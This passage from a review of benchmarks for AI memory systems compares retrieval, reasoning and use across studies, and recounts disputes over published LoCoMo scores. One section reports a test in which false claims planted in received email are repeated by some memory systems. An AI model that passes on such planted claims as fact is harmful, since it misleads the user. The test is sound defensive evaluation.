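HippoRAG and LiCoMemory organize the history as a graph of linked entities and facts. HippoRAG searches once per question, while LiCoMemory lets the model follow links over several searches. Shao and colleagues ran both on 2,000 LongMemEval queries at each history length, using three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 (8, 32 and 235 billion parameters).

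| Answering model | Memory system | Pass@2, evidence only | Pass@2, 400 added sessions | Over budget, 400 added | 90th percentile of calls, 400 added | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HippoRAG | 78.2% | 58.2% | 0% | 1 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | LiCoMemory | 53.5% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | HippoRAG | 82.6% | 63.5% | 0% | 1 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | LiCoMemory | 78.6% | 78.5% | 15.7% | 4 | over 400 |
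| Qwen3-235B | HippoRAG | 84.8% | 68.8% | 0% | 1 | 300 |
| Qwen3-235B | LiCoMemory | 81.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% | 2 | over 400 |

When the history contained only the evidence, HippoRAG led with all three answering models. With 400 irrelevant sessions added, it scored 16 to 20 points lower, and LiCoMemory led by 15 points with Qwen3-32B and by 11 with Qwen3-235B. The margins of error are about two points, so the change in ranking is unlikely to be due to chance.

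HippoRAG never exceeded the budget, so all of its failures were wrong answers. The researchers think the cause was a growing number of passages that could fill a fixed number of places in the search results. That is plausible, but the wrong-within-budget share also includes cases where the search worked and the model misread the results, and any mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o-mini.

LiCoMemory's results depend heavily on the answering model. Qwen3-8B often kept searching past the two-call limit, while Qwen3-235B rarely did. With Qwen3-8B, Pass@2 fell by only 1.3 points as the history grew, but it was already well under the 70% threshold with no added sessions. For this model, the ranking of LiCoMemory and HippoRAG also depends on the call limit. At 400 added sessions, HippoRAG leads 58.2% to 52.2% with a limit of two calls, but LiCoMemory leads 63.1% to 58.2% with a limit of five.

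Mem0 did much worse than either, and it failed in different ways with small and large models. In a test of 500 queries, its Pass@2 at 400 added sessions was 13% with Qwen3-8B, 7% with Qwen3-32B and 17% with Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-8B stopped within two calls and gave a wrong answer on 85.6% of queries. The larger models usually went over budget (83.6% of queries for Qwen3-32B and 79.2% for Qwen3-235B). Better search results might help the small model, while the large ones seem to need a better rule for when to stop.

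On LoCoMo, the ranking of HippoRAG and LiCoMemory did not change under any of the three models. Shao and colleagues used 282 questions and the same numbers of added sessions, and the two systems' scores fell by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. Most of these scores have margins of error of around six points, so small effects would be hard to see, but a 20-point loss like the one on LongMemEval would have been obvious. The effect of a growing history therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the memory system.

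### What the call budget leaves out

The budget counts only the answering model's calls. HippoRAG's single call starts a computation across its whole graph but still counts as one call, however much work that computation takes. The budget also excludes the work of building the graph. Pass@2 is therefore a poor guide to which system needs less computation.

The researchers also let every search run to its end and applied the two-call limit afterwards, but a model working under an enforced limit might have used its calls differently. A related experiment suggests that such settings matter. The researchers reran the LiCoMemory runs in which the model had made exactly two calls under a low step cap, this time with a cap of six. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy without a call budget rose by 1.7 points across the five lengths, but Pass@2 fell from 61.5% to 52.8% because the model often kept searching when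 it could. LiCoMemory's weak Pass@2 with this model is therefore partly a result of the test setup.

The breakdown point also depends on an arbitrary threshold of 70%. HippoRAG with Qwen3-235B has a breakdown point of 300 sessions, but it scored 68.8% at 400. The Pass@B scores at each length are more informative.

### Nine weeks with six invented users

In ordinary use, a history grows because new things happen to the user. Quentin Spencer, an independent researcher, tested this kind of growth in *Ground Truth First* (2026). Spencer started with the answer key and derived the conversations from it. Most memory benchmarks do the reverse, so a misreading of a conversation becomes an error in the key.

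A program first writes a script of a fictional person's life. For each fact, the script records when it is true, how quickly it is likely to change, and whether the assistant learns it from a chat, a sent email or a received email. A language model then turns the script into chats and emails, and a checking step confirms that every scripted fact appears in the text. The program writes the questions and answers from the script alone. A model that can read the entire text then attempts each question, and Spencer drops the questions it fails. In one batch, 215 of 220 questions passed. The checking step doesn't look for extra facts that the language model made up, so the text may still contain some.

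For the main test, Spencer generated nine weeks of history for each of six users and asked 108 questions as of weeks 3, 6 and 9. Every system used the same answering model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and answered each question three times. Four memory designs took part:

- the curated map, a single document that a language model keeps within a fixed size
- the vector store, which keeps every record and searches by embedding
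- the graph store, which keeps every fact as a link between entities, along with its source
- the layered system, which combines a graph store and dated records of events with a size-limited summary

There were two controls, one with no memory and one in which the model read the full transcript.

| System, best at week 9 first | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered system | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
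| Graph store | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Full transcript | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| Curated map | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Vector store | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The curated map led the memory systems at week 3 but was 12 points behind the graph store by week 9. New facts arrive during the test, and the right answers change with the date of the question. The full-transcript score rose by 6.5 points over the same period, so the later questions may have been somewhat easier, and the graph store's rise doesn't mean that a longer history helped it. Comparisons between systems in the same week are safer because all of them answered the same questions.

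### Eviction, and how much it explains

Spencer attributes the reversal to eviction, or deleting records to stay within a size limit. The curated map supplied about 1,180 tokens per question at both week 3 and week 9. Once the map is full, new facts can be added only by deleting older ones. On questions about each user's earliest facts, the map's accuracy fell from 96.3% at week 3 to 72.2% at week 9. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 100% for the graph store, which deletes nothing. With the full transcript, the model answered 160 of 162 such questions correctly across the three dates, so the early facts were still easy to recover from the text.

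This is good evidence that eviction made the map lose early facts, but that loss explains only part of the reversal. The map was 17 answers ahead of the graph store at week 3 and 39 behind at week 9, a swing of 56. On questions about early facts, the map lost 13 correct answers and the graph store gained three, which accounts for 16 of the 56. Eviction may have hurt the map on other questions too, but it can't explain why the graph store trailed the full transcript by 6.5 points at week 3.

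The vector store never deleted a record, but its accuracy on early facts still fell from 88.9% to 70.4% because newer records with similar wording displaced the old ones in the search results.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of loss on longer histories of 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, using fixed scoring rules instead of a judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, two systems that repeatedly rewrite a summary had lost 88% of the tested facts by the last session. A plain retrieval system lost none, but its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 points between sessions 8 and 50 as similar material accumulated. With a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, one of the summarizing systems lost 56% of the facts and the other lost 97%, while the plain retrieval system's accuracy fell by the same 37 points.

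### A second judge and the full transcript

Claude Sonnet 5 marked the answers in Spencer's study. To check whether the reversal depended on this judge, Spencer had DeepSeek V3.2, a model from another company, mark 8,985 of them again. The two judges agreed on 87.9% of these. DeepSeek V3.2 was much stricter. It rejected 1,029 answers that Claude Sonnet 5 had accepted and accepted only 54 that Claude Sonnet 5 had rejected.

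The reversal held under both judges. Spencer found that, between weeks 3 and 9, the graph store gained an average of 17.3 points relative to the map under the first judge, with gains for five users and no change for the sixth (p = 0.063). Under the second judge, it gained an average of 24.1 points, with gains for all six users (p = 0.031). With six users, 0.031 is the lowest p-value this test can give, because if each user's change were equally likely to go in either direction, all six would agree in 2 cases out of 64.

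At week 9, the layered system led the full transcript by 93.2% to 88.9% under the first judge. Under the second, the full transcript led, with 272 correct answers out of 324 against 260. Neither was clearly more accurate, but the layered system needed only about half as many tokens per question.

That saving is small in absolute terms because these histories are short. The full transcripts in Spencer's tests run from about 2,800 to 5,200 tokens, so nine weeks of a simulated user's history is hardly longer than the evidence-only histories Shao and colleagues started with. The map overflowed early because its limit was so low. A product with room for 50,000 tokens of notes would presumably start evicting notes much later, so week 9 has no special significance.

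### Planted claims in received email

The script also let Spencer test whether a system repeats false claims, such as an invented debt, that other people planted in the user's email. This test used a separate group of 14 users with short histories. Each system answered one such question per user three times, for a total of 42 trials.

The graph store never presented a planted claim as fact, and neither did the model when it read the full transcript. The curated map and the layered system each did so on two of the 14 questions. According to Spencer, this is because the graph store records a stranger's statement as that person's claim and the transcript shows who sent the email, while a summary can keep the claim but lose its source. The difference between two failures and none is too small to establish this. Even with no failures in 14 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%.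 The attacks were also simple and did not adapt to the system being tested.

Caution about received email also makes a system miss true information. Five of the 220 questions failed the check because the checking model did not state facts that appeared only in someone else's email. A system that treats all incoming mail as unreliable would resist planted claims, but it would also miss a relative's message about a change of venue.

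### How far the reversals generalize

Spencer tested only six users, with one answering model. The users were all synthetic and probably tidier than real people, and four of them share one of the generator's basic profiles, so their working lives have the same outline. Spencer had not yet released the study's data when the paper appeared. Spencer also publishes Veracium, an open-source memory library built on the layered design. Spencer's interest in the library matters most for claims about the layered system, which Spencer designed after seeing how earlier versions did on the short histories. It matters less for the reversal between the map and the graph store, and Spencer does report the results in which the full transcript beat the layered system.

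Other studies give mixed support. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 20 simulated users and asked about the same facts at up to eight points in a growing history. Among 13 systems, full context with Qwen3.5-35B ranked first at the two earliest points, with 61.3% accuracy, and tenth at the two latest, with 27.9%. A version of HippoRAG rose from second to first, although its accuracy fell from 56.8% to 36.5%. The retrieval and memory systems all answered with GPT-4o-mini, so comparing them with full context on Qwen3.5-35B varies both the method and the answering model. Among the systems using GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG led at both the earliest and latest points.

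Pakhomov and colleagues found that full context beat Mem0 on simple facts about the user at every history length tested.

Two systems are most likely to change order when the history outgrows a limit that only one of them has, such as a maximum store size, a fixed number of search results or a context window. The order can hold over a wide range of history lengths if both systems stay well within their limits or if one is much better throughout.

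A score at one length can support a choice between systems for histories of about that length, with the same answering model and budget, but not a claim that a system scales. With Qwen3-235B, HippoRAG led by 3 points on the evidence alone, while LiCoMemory led by 11 with 400 added sessions. A claim about scaling requires scores from at least two lengths, one of them beyond the system's own limits. The scores themselves matter as well as the drop between them, since LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B lost almost nothing and still failed nearly half the questions.

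## Does a high score show retrieval, reasoning or use?

Two systems tested at the same history length can have similar answer accuracy but fail for different reasons. One may find the evidence but reason badly with it, while the other often misses evidence it could have reasoned about correctly. A system may also answer every direct question about a fact but never apply it unprompted. For the user with the 45-minute commute, retrieval means finding the podcast request, and reasoning means working out when to leave for a nine o'clock meeting. Use means pointing out, without being asked, that a new 8:15 meeting will require an early start.

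### Opposite weaknesses, similar scores

A short formula shows how retrieval and reasoning combine:

accuracy = r·u + (1 − r)·g

Here r is retrieval recall, u is answer accuracy on questions where the system retrieved the evidence, and g is answer accuracy on the other questions, where the model has to guess or rely on general knowledge.

Take two invented systems, both with g = 0.10:

- The strong searcher has r = 0.95 and u = 0.75, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 71.8%.
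- The strong reasoner has r = 0.75 and u = 0.95, so its accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 73.8%.

The scores are only two points apart, but the strong searcher needs better reasoning and the strong reasoner needs better retrieval. Perfect retrieval would raise the strong searcher's score only to 75%, but the strong reasoner's to 95%. The two-point difference comes entirely from guessing, because the strong reasoner misses the evidence more often and so has more chances to guess correctly.

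In real tests, g can be much higher than 0.10. When Wu and colleagues added extracted facts to the search keys on LongMemEval, answer accuracy (65.7%) was higher than retrieval recall (64.4%), so GPT-4o must have answered some questions correctly without the full evidence. If it was as accurate when the search returned all the evidence as when it was given only the evidence (87%), g was about 0.27. The search probably returned part of the evidence for many of the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without all of it.

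*DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, has a design rule that would remove this complication. An agent with perfect memory should be able to solve every test, and one with no memory should be able to solve none. If the tests meet this rule, g is zero and accuracy is r·u.

### Giving the model the evidence

The evidence-only control gives an estimate of u. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.8% on LongMemEval-S, which suggests that most of those questions require little reasoning once the model has the evidence.

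*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) is at the other extreme, with 1,604 questions about 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens each. A typical question asks which conclusions fail after a laboratory sample turns out to be contaminated, and which still hold because other evidence supports them. A program generates a graph of what depends on what and computes the answers from it, so the researchers know exactly which evidence each question needs. A language model then turns the graph into prose. The researchers also dropped 190 questions that at least two of three models could answer without the case file, which keeps g low.

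None of the sixteen systems they tested exceeded 22.4% accuracy. Even when a system retrieved all the evidence for a question, it answered wrongly about four times in five, so u was about 0.2. In a control, the researchers gave the model the true dependency graph instead of the prose, and accuracy reached 54.6%. On questions that ask for a chain of evidence, accuracy in this control fell from 100% for chains of three or four steps to 50% for chains of ten.

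RECON's questions are answerable. When engineering students received only the relevant entries and the links between them, their majority answer matched the answer key on 173 of 200 questions, and a review of the other 27 found no errors in the key. But a low RECON score is weak evidence against a memory system, because the answering model can fail even when the memory system returns all the evidence.

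Tests that supply the evidence can also miss a problem. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value available in the original history, the value that remains in the store, and the value a particular model gets from the store. In the paper's example, an agent predicts whether one project is finished, whether a second has a valid audit receipt, and whether a joint release that requires both can go ahead. Each of the first two facts is equally likely to be true or false. The penalty for an error is 1/4 on each of the first two predictions and 1/2 on the third.

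The lowest possible expected loss is 3/8 with no memory, 1/4 with only the first fact, and zero with both facts. A store that kept only the first fact therefore makes a loss reduction of 1/8 possible, out of a maximum of 3/8. But a model that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing still has a loss of 3/8, as if it had no memory. A test that supplies both facts would give this model a perfect score, even though the model gains nothing from its actual store. Real searches often return only part of the evidence, so u measured with complete evidence can be too optimistic.

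Retrieval recall can also be low either because the system discarded the fact or because it kept the fact but failed to find it. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes on AMA-Bench, a benchmark of questions about records of agents at work. For 60 questions, they had a coding agent check whether each system's store still contained the answer.

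| System | Answer still in the store (60 questions) | Average score on AMA-Bench's three domains |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 10% | 20.8% |
| SimpleMem | 35% | 13.4% |
| AMA-Agent | 83% | 21.3% |
| PlugMem | 98% | 19.9% |

HippoRAG and PlugMem scored within a point of each other, but they lost information at different stages. HippoRAG lost most of the answers when it built its store, because its graph had no place for step numbers and actions. PlugMem kept the raw record, but its search returned short notes that left out the details. HippoRAG scored higher than its store should allow, so some of its correct answers probably came from guessing or partial information, though the 60 questions may also have been unrepresentative.

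### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

Retrieval and reasoning both vary with the type of question, so a benchmark's average score depends on its mix of question types. The 1,540 LoCoMo questions that most papers use fall into four categories. Single-hop questions need one passage, multi-hop questions combine several, temporal questions concern dates and order, and open-domain questions also require general knowledge. The next table gives invented scores for two systems, A and B.

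| Category | Questions | Share | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | 54.6% | 95 | 80 |
| Temporal | 321 | 20.8% | 50 | 75 |
| Multi-hop | 282 | 18.3% | 60 | 65 |
| Open-domain | 96 | 6.2% | 50 | 60 |
| Pooled average | 1,540 | | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Category average | | | 63.8 | 70.0 |

A leads on the pooled average, which counts every question equally, because more than half of the questions are single-hop. If every category counts equally instead, B leads because it is better in three of the four.

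The pooled average suits an assistant whose users ask each type of question as often as it appears in LoCoMo, but there is no particular reason to expect that they do. The category average gives one open-domain question almost nine times the weight of a single-hop question. It is also noisier, because there are only 96 open-domain questions and a score near 50% on them has a margin of error of about ten points. Neither average is the correct one, but publishing the category scores lets readers apply their own weights.

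LongMemEval has a different mix of question types. A breakdown by CortexDB, which develops a memory system, lists 133 temporal questions, 133 that combine several sessions, 78 about updated facts, and 156 that depend on a single session. Single-session questions make up 31% of the total, while single-hop questions make up 55% of LoCoMo. If A and B kept their scores on the matching types, B would lead by 73.7% to 69.8% on the pooled average, excluding the questions about updates.

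Similar reversals occur with real models. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all five LoCoMo categories, including the adversarial questions, which a model should challenge or decline to answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 56.9% and GPT-5-nano 55.0%. But GPT-5-nano did better in every category except the adversarial one, where it scored 17.5% and Qwen3-8B scored 53.5%. Without that category, which many papers drop, GPT-5-nano would lead by about eight points.

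### MemPalace: retrieval recall read as answer accuracy

In 2026, the retrieval recall of MemPalace, a widely publicized memory system, was presented as if it were comparable with answer accuracy. MemPalace is open-source software that stores conversations word for word and files them in "wings" and "rooms", modelled on the memory palaces of antiquity. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that it collected more than 47,000 GitHub stars within two weeks of its launch in April 2026.

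MemPalace's best-known result, 96.6% on LongMemEval, was retrieval recall among the top five search results. No model answered any of the questions, but early comparison tables listed the figure in the same columns as other systems' answer accuracy. The developers acknowledged the error on April 14, 2026, after a community audit. They noted in MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) that a system can have 100% retrieval recall and 40% answer accuracy. The project's page now labels the 96.6% as recall and omits competitors, on the grounds that setting recall beside answer accuracy "is not an honest comparison".

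By the formula's rough estimate, recall of 96.6% would produce about 84% accuracy, plus any lucky guesses, if GPT-4o answered 87% of questions correctly once it had the evidence. Even that may be too high because, according to Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*, the measure is "recall_any@5", which counts a search as successful if any one of the relevant sessions is among the top five. A question that requires adding up expenses from three sessions would count as a success even if the search found only one of them. Vectorize makes a competing system, Hindsight, and its claim that recall is always higher than answer accuracy is too strong, since Wu and colleagues' experiment found the opposite.

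The developers also withdrew two claims of 100% recall from their comparison tables. On LoCoMo, MemPalace could retrieve up to 50 sessions, but each conversation has only 19 to 32, so it returned all of them. With plain search and a limit of ten sessions, recall was 60.3%. On LongMemEval, the developers had reached 100% after inspecting three wrong answers and adjusting the system to fix them. On 450 questions they had not used for tuning, recall was 98.4%.

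The 96.6% is a valid recall figure, and the developers reproduced it for their correction. But Dey and Viradecha attribute it to word-for-word storage and a standard embedding model, not to the palace structure. In an independent test that Vectorize cites, recall fell to 89.4% with the rooms switched on.

### Knowing a fact without using it

A direct question signals to the model that there is something to look up. In ordinary conversation, the model has to notice this itself, or "know to remember", as *DolphinBench* puts it.

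*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) compared the two situations using real conversations. Forty people talked for four months with an AI diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini. From 1,872 sessions, the researchers collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation, and wrote 316 questions about the facts involved. With every earlier turn in its context, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Its natural replies mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts.

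One user planned to relax with music that the assistant had recommended. The model wished the user "calm and comfort" but named no music. When the researchers asked directly, it listed the recommended artists.

The 71-point gap exaggerates the problem, because a good reply doesn't have to mention every fact. The researchers' example of an ideal reply to this user names just one of the musicians. They also judged whether each reply showed any memory of the topic, which is a fairer test, and GPT-4.1-mini passed in 22.2% of cases. Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed in 53.4% and 32.9% of cases when they had only a summary of earlier conversations. Giving these models more of the history raised their accuracy on direct questions by more than 30 points but did not consistently improve their natural replies.

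A ranking based on direct questions can reverse in conversation. Mem0 and Letta, the successor to MemGPT, did worse than full context on direct questions but much better than full context in conversation.

| Memory, with GPT-4.1-mini | Direct questions answered correctly | Replies that showed memory of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier turns in context | 78.8% | 22.2% |
| Letta | 61.4% | 56.9% |
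| Mem0 | 41.5% | 58.3% |

Letta and Mem0 differ by one moment out of 72 in the last column, and Letta also writes its replies differently. But both score far higher than full context.

To find out where the failure occurs, Sumida and colleagues had the model first list up to five relevant details from earlier conversations, then write its reply with that list as notes. The list contained the right details in 48 cases, but the reply left them out in 37 of those. In those 37 cases, retrieval had worked and the model failed to use the details when it wrote the reply.

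Users also seem to care more about whether a system uses its memory in replies than whether it answers direct questions accurately. Across 48 sessions, satisfaction correlated with whether the reply showed memory (0.29) but not with accuracy on direct questions (0.03). This is moderate evidence at best, since the sessions came from 16 users and the p-value was 0.046. More reminders are not always better. In eight sessions where the companion brought up an old topic at a bad moment, ratings were about half a standard deviation below the user's average.

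*We Are What We Remember* (2026) found a similar gap in conversations with fictional characters. Its own system, MindMem, had the smallest gap of the memory systems tested, but still scored 20.1 points higher on direct questions than on using the same information in dialogue. In 36 situations where four systems had all answered every related direct question correctly, the systems still differed in how often they used the information, with MindMem 19.4 points ahead of the next best.

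LoCoMo-Plus, introduced by Li and colleagues, tests whether a model uses earlier facts that limit what a good answer can be. For example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting few distractions, then much later asks whether to start a new TV series. Many replies are acceptable, but a good one takes the exam into account. The researchers removed cases in which the question resembled the earlier remark, so similarity search is little help in finding it.

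Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on LoCoMo-Plus, 26.1%, compared with 71.8% on ordinary LoCoMo questions. With GPT-4o as the answering model, scores fell from 63.0% on LoCoMo to 21.1% on LoCoMo-Plus with full context, from 59.6% to 17.2% with A-Mem, and from 57.2% to 15.8% with Mem0. For A-Mem and Mem0, these results don't show whether the system failed to find the relevant earlier remark or failed to apply it. The full-context models were given the remark, so their main problem was applying it. None of these models is current, and newer ones may do considerably better.

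### MERIT: acting on a remembered fact

Agents have to turn memories into actions, such as refunding the right amount. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that measures this in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, the agent learns a fact, such as an agreed refund, and is told not to act on it yet. In a later session, it has to act on it, and a program checks the result. In the hardest version, the fact changes in between and only the latest value counts.

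Two safeguards keep g near zero. An automated check confirms that the fact appears nowhere in the later session or in the records the agent can consult. The program also counts a success only if the agent completes the action during that session, because in early runs some agents issued the refund too soon and got credit for it later. Without memory, agents succeeded on none of the tasks that depend on earlier facts.

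The researchers then checked whether agents acted on what the memory returned. With embedding retrieval and GPT-4.1-mini, the memory returned the latest value of a changed fact in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them (55%).

This figure comes from only 55 sessions, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. It is probably also somewhat low, because the tracing program looks for exact text. A person who checked 100 sessions found that the program had missed seven cases of use and wrongly counted none. The search often returned the old value beside the new one without showing which was newer, and some agents picked the old one or asked the user, so the agents were not simply ignoring their memory. When agents received the full history in order, they succeeded in 95% to 100% of these tasks.

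Memory designs that replace old values did better than retrieval. The next table gives success rates for changed facts in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 90 / 95 / 30% | 70 / 45 / 60% | 70 / 38 / 37% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 90 / 100% | 98 / 80 / 100% |
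| Store of facts, overwritten when they change | 100 / 100 / 70% | 100 / 100 / 90% | 93 / 90 / 90% |

Embedding retrieval was also erratic. In customer support, three runs with GPT-4.1-mini that differed only in random seed scored 45%, 90% and 75%. Adding retrieval to the store of facts made it perform worse, because retrieval brought back old values. When the researchers planted outdated records in customer support, this combination lost 25 points, the only statistically significant loss.

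These results apply to particular implementations as much as to types of memory. An earlier summary that just cut off old text scored 0%, 15% and 0% on changed facts with GPT-4.1-mini, while a summary written by a language model scored 100%, 70% and 100%.

MERIT also divides the gain in success by the extra cost. The best memory in each domain gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much gain per dollar as the full history and cost around a tenth of a cent per session.

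A low score doesn't always mean that memory failed. In a separate check on customer support, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of tasks when given the full history. It quoted the right refund but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying it, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's own statement. A company would arguably want this. Mishra and Mishra therefore recommend comparing each model's scores with its own full-history result.

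### Longer tasks and other settings

MERIT's actions are simple once the agent has the fact, but each subtask in *MemoryArena* is hard even apart from its demands on memory. The next table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-5-mini completed.

| Task | Full history | Five memory systems, average | Four RAG systems, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel planning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
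| Web search | 6% | 15% | 19% |
| Mathematics | 21% | 16% | 23% |
| Physics | 50% | 33% | 48% |

*MemoryArena* concludes that near-perfect scores on benchmarks like LoCoMo do not carry over to tasks like its own. The results support that, but they don't show that memory is the main obstacle. In travel planning, the agent has to fill a 30-slot itinerary that has exactly one valid solution, and it failed every time even with the full history. A task that no system completes can't rank the systems, so partial credit is more useful here. Agents met 52% of the travel constraints with the full history, 49% with RAG and 24% with the memory systems, which suggests that the memory systems lost details the plan needed. Memory helped most in web search, where a single task can produce more than 120,000 tokens of history.

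Chen and colleagues tested whether a system that does well in one setting also does well in others. They ran eight systems, including full context, and a general-purpose agent that searches raw text files in five settings: personal chat, a large document collection, records of agents at work, MemoryAgentBench, and live tasks. Mem-T had the highest LoCoMo score (66.5%) but the lowest score on AMA-Bench's database questions (10.0%). The file-searching agent had the best average rank overall, despite the lowest LoCoMo score (45.0%).

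The leading approach narrowly beat full context, with an average rank of 3.67 against 4.00. Chen and colleagues have an interest in this result because they built their own system on the same idea. On live tasks, most of the differences between systems were within the noise.

### The case for recall tests

Recall tests are still worth running. They are cheap because they need no answering model, and they avoid judging errors. One user reproduced MemPalace's 96.6% on a desktop computer in under five minutes. Tests of use can also be cheap to run, as MERIT's 23,440 main sessions cost $42.57 in total, but they can be a lot of work to build. Each mathematics or physics task in MemoryArena took a specialist eight to ten hours.

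Recall tests also locate faults. If an agent fails to plan a trip, a developer can't tell from the failure whether to fix the store, the search or the model. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specific test, with 150 pairs of statements that each contain an event ("Jon was fired") and someone's opinion of it ("Gina thinks Jon being fired was a mistake"). In searches for the event, ordinary embedding retrieval returned the opinion in 64 cases. The paper's own system, which labels opinions as opinions, did so in nine. The pairs are artificial, but the test identifies one fault and a way to fix it, which an overall accuracy score would not.

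Direct questions are useful for the same reason. Sumida and colleagues could trace the failure to the writing of the reply only because they had first shown that the model could find the facts. If the answers can't be guessed, accuracy also can't exceed recall, r. Low recall is therefore enough to reject a system for such questions, though choosing one takes more evidence than high recall.

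## Why does the same system get different scores on the same benchmark?

Published LoCoMo scores for Zep, a commercial memory system that stores conversations as a graph of dated facts, range from 58% to 95%. Some of the range comes from changes to Zep itself. The rest comes from testing choices that the percentage alone doesn't show, such as how the tester configured the system, which questions counted, and how strictly the judge marked the answers.

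### The dispute between Mem0, Zep and Letta

In 2025, three companies with competing products published conflicting LoCoMo results. The first, from the company Mem0, appeared in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which compared the company's system with several others, using GPT-4o-mini throughout and averaging ten runs.

| Method | Answer accuracy | Tokens supplied per question |
|---|---|---|
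| Full context | 72.9% | 26,031 |
| Mem0, graph version | 68.4% | 3,616 |
| Mem0 | 66.9% | 1,764 |
| Zep | 66.0% | 3,911 |
| Best RAG setting | 61.0% | about 512 |
| LangMem | 58.1% | 127 |
| ChatGPT's memory | 52.9% | 4,437 |

Both versions of Mem0 scored higher than the other memory systems but lower than full context. The paper's case for Mem0 is therefore mostly about speed and cost. Mem0 answered 95% of questions within 1.4 seconds, while full context took up to 17.1 seconds.

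According to Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Mem0 made three mistakes when it set up Zep. Mem0 gave both speakers the role of user, although the structure it chose in Zep expects one user and one assistant. It added dates to the text of messages instead of using Zep's field for them. It also ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, which would slow Zep down but should not change its answers. With its own setup, Zep scored 75.1%. Zep reran only its own system and took every other score from Mem0's paper, so in this comparison each company had configured its own product.

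The 75.1% was Zep's second figure. According to Atlan, a data-governance company, Zep first claimed 84%, and Mem0 replied that the correct score was 58.44% because Zep had wrongly included LoCoMo's adversarial questions. Zep acknowledges that it miscalculated the first score.

Zep's error may have been to count correct answers to the 446 adversarial questions but still divide by the usual 1,540. A score of 58.44% on the usual questions is 900 correct answers, so about 394 correct adversarial answers would have been enough to reach 84%. Dividing by all 1,986 questions would have given at most 68%, even if every adversarial answer were correct. This error would not explain why the two companies' corrected figures still differ by almost 17 points.

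Letta, the company behind MemGPT, then reported in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) that plain file search did better than Mem0. Letta put the LoCoMo conversations in files and gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini ordinary search tools. The agent had to start with a search, and could reword its query and search again until it was ready to answer. The agent scored 74.0%.

Letta concludes that an agent's skill with its tools matters more than the choice of memory tool. Letta sells a platform for building agents, so it benefits from this conclusion, though its result does support it. Letta doesn't name the judge or give the number of runs in its post, so its one-point lead over Mem0's full-context figure is weak evidence of a real difference. Letta also questioned the MemGPT results in Mem0's paper, because its own team could not see how to load LoCoMo into MemGPT without major changes.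 Chhikara and colleagues list MemGPT among methods with previously published results, so they may not have run it themselves.

Mem0 and Zep have since released new versions and published much higher scores, and each company ranks itself first on LoCoMo. Mem0 reports 92.5% for itself and 83% for Zep, while Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0. They disagree even more on LongMemEval, where Mem0 reports 94.4% for itself and 71.2% for Zep, and Zep reports 90.2% for itself and 90.4% for Mem0. The 71.2% comes from an older test of Zep with GPT-4o.

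Outside checks have not settled the matter. Hebb Mind, a competing memory project, reports in *LoCoMo* that Mem0's public test code does not reproduce the 91.6%. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* cites "third-party tests" by another competitor, ByteRover, which put Zep at 75.1% and Mem0 at 66.9%. Zep and Mem0 published the same figures for themselves in 2025, so ByteRover may have copied them instead of running its own tests. Mem0 also acknowledges that the leaderboard's scores come from different models, judges and retrieval settings.

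### Settings that move the score

Retrieval settings alone can change a score by more than the gap between the scores the companies reported in 2025. Mem0 reproduces six LoCoMo scores that Zep published for its own system under different retrieval settings. They range from 62% to 83%, apparently depending on how many items the system returned for each question.

The same problem affects the RAG baseline in Mem0's paper. Chhikara and colleagues tried several chunk sizes but never retrieved more than two chunks per question. The best setting used two chunks of 256 tokens, less than a third of the text that Mem0 supplied. Going from one chunk to two raised accuracy from 50.2% to 61.0%, so a third or fourth might well have raised it further. They stopped at two because, at the largest chunk size, more would cover an entire conversation. But ten chunks of 256 tokens would cover only about a tenth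 of one. Mem0's six-point lead over RAG may therefore be partly due to how little text RAG was allowed to retrieve.

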